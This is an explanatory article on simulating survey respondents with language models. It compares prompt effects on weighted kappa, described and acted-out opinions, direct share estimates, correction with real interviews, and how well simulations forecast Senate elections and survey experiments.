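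In the German question, real people could pick at most two issues, and their choices add up to 192 per cent. Two models gave probabilities that added up to 620 and 760 per cent, and these probabilities had much larger errors than the ticked boxes. After Doudkin scaled them down to a total that the question allowed, they were more accurate than the ticked boxes by 12.8 and 9.8 points.

### Individual accuracy against the overall distribution

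The invented town has the same trade-off as the race labels in voter files. Sampled answers would reproduce its totals on average but get only 152 people right instead of 200. A researcher who keeps whichever prompt gets the most individuals right may therefore be making the simulated population less like the real one.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested prompts on both goals at once. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of each of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The models predicted how each person had answered two questions about vaccines.

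Among the real respondents, 70 per cent agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed and 4 per cent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 per cent would disagree, about eight times the true share. The models rarely predicted the neutral answer, which made up none of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions, 1 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's and 5 per cent of Claude's. On the other question, about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini predicted the middle answer for 86 per cent of people, so it was not simply avoiding the middle of the scale.

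Huang and Lee compared the models with a simple statistical formula that used the same six traits and had been fitted to other respondents' answers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a score that penalises large misses more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if predictions and answers were paired at random)

Perfect predictions score 1, and random pairing scores 0. The language model scored clearly lower than the formula in four of the six combinations of model and question.

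Huang and Lee then changed the prompt by moving the person's party to the start or middle of the description and rewriting the casual request as a formal survey record. Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven gains remained clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the question about oversight, putting the party first in a formal record raised kappa by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.07 for Gemini.

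When results were averaged over the three positions for the party, the formal prompts raised Claude's kappa on the oversight question but moved its predicted distribution further from the real one. The other two models did not show this pattern. A researcher who tested only Claude, and only its agreement with individual respondents, would have chosen a prompt that made its estimate of public opinion worse.

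Part of the apparent gain for individuals came from how kappa is calculated. Kappa can rise because the squared error shrinks or because the predictions are more spread out, which increases the error under random pairing. For example, if the average squared error grows from 0.50 to 0.52 while the error under random pairing grows from 0.80 to 0.90, kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.42, although the predictions are less accurate. In eight of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, including Claude's, the squared error rose too.

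Predictions of individuals' answers unavoidably vary less than the real answers, because six traits can't account for every difference between people. On the two questions, the statistical formula's predictions had 71 and 83 per cent of the variance of the real answers, while GPT-5.4-mini's had about a quarter.

Huang and Lee also checked whether their decision rule, which kept the most common of ten replies to each question, caused this. Using one randomly chosen reply instead hardly changed the variety of GPT-5.4-mini's answers. This rules out taking the most common reply as the cause, but not the low temperature of 0.2, at which a single reply was already likely to match the model's top choice.

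### Describing opinion and acting it out

A model can also state directly what share of a group would give each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured this difference in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), using questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions.

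They told three open models to respond as a typical member of each population. For the acted-out opinion, they used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, with no sampling or voting. For the described opinion, they asked the model to write a percentage for each answer.

| Measure | Acted out | Described | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with real opinion (1 is perfect) | 0.765–0.804 | 0.843–0.875 | |
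| Closeness of the most likely answer to people's most common one (1 is perfect) | 0.748–0.813 | 0.765–0.809 | |
| Spread across answers (entropy; 0 means all on one answer) | 0.17–0.51 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.77 |

The two methods were about equally good at finding the most common answer. The descriptions matched people's answers better because they spread the probability over several answers, while the acted-out opinions concentrated it on one or two.

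One reason may be that choosing the most likely answer discards all the others when a model answers as a single person, but not when it estimates percentages. If the most likely text is "60 per cent for, 40 per cent against", it still includes the minority. The models may also have read many reports of poll results, which state opinions as percentages.

A model can match a population's opinions well without knowing much about that population, however. When one model described opinions without being told whose, its descriptions matched Mongolian opinion second best out of 66 populations, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options, so a flat guess matched them well. The descriptions in the table are also somewhat flatter than real opinion.

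The described and acted-out opinions also had different most likely answers on 37 per cent of the questions. Liu and colleagues see this as a problem for evaluation, because a model can score well for a description that doesn't match what it would answer. Their remedy is to mix the two:

mixed probability = w × acted-out probability + (1 − w) × described probability

Suppose a model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent when it acts out a group, but describes the group as 35 per cent A, 45 per cent B and 20 per cent C. A mixture with a weight of 0.2 on the behaviour and 0.8 on the description gives 46 per cent to A, 38 per cent to B and 16 per cent to C. A leads, as in the model's behaviour, and the minority answers keep a share. Across six models and three sets of questions, mixing raised the share of questions on which the leading answer matched the model's behaviour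 from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent. It also increased the distance from real opinion, measured as the share of probability placed on the wrong answers, from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent.

The mixture is therefore useful for predicting how a model will behave, but the plain description is a better guide to what people think.

Simulating individuals may be unnecessary. Doudkin asked each model directly what share of the population would choose each option, without mentioning any individual, and averaged 20 replies. The average error was 6.3 points, against 12.4 for the simulated panels, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Averaging the simulated people's probabilities, scaled where necessary, reduced the error to 5.3 points but beat the direct question in only four of the nine. A simulated panel's match with a published poll is therefore little evidence that its members resemble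 real people, since a model can produce the same totals without simulating anyone.

### More agents, newer models and a few real answers

Morris and colleagues also tried simulating 5,000 people instead of 500, which barely improved accuracy. A larger sample reduces random error, but it repeats any error the model makes about a type of person. Newer models, combinations of models and access to current news did not help either.

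A more promising approach is to interview some real people and use their answers to correct the model. In an exploratory analysis of 30 demographic groups, Doudkin found that the models' estimates partly reflected which groups would choose an option more often but got the levels wrong. If a model overstates support by 15 points in the groups that a pollster has interviewed, the pollster can subtract 15 points from its estimates for the others. This kind of correction reduced the error, but Doudkin chose the analysis after seeing the data and does not claim that it beats pollsters' existing methods for estimating opinion in small groups. Without real answers, neither the simulated panels nor the direct question did better than assuming that three small groups had the same views as the whole country.

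### Forecasting elections and experiments

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical account of silicon sampling, Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. Forecasters don't need to talk to anyone if their model predicts well, and an election provides a clear test. In 14 Senate races in November 2026, the synthetic data was less accurate than polling but not useless. It missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*.

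Unlike an election poll, a poll about hardship or policy has no later result to forecast. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the centre's survey methods, argues that polls also give people a voice, which language models would not replace by imitating respondents more accurately.

The best evidence for simulation comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen people different versions of a text and compare the average answers. The difference is called the treatment effect. According to Huang and Lee, an earlier study found that simulated national samples predicted the results of such experiments about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of thousands of ordinary people.

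Predicting a difference can be easier than predicting a level, because an error that affects both levels equally cancels out. Suppose an argument raises real support for a policy from 40 to 46 per cent, while a model predicts 70 per cent before the argument and 78 after. The model is about 30 points off on both levels but only two points off on the effect.

According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), earlier work found that language models often get the direction of an effect right but overestimate its size. Choosing only the most likely answer can exaggerate an effect in this way, or hide it. If an argument raises support within one type of person from 48 to 52 per cent, simulated support rises from zero to 100 per cent. If it raises support from 40 to 46 per cent, the simulation shows no effect. A campaign could still use a simulation to decide which of several leaflets to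 test on real voters, but not to estimate how many votes a leaflet would win.
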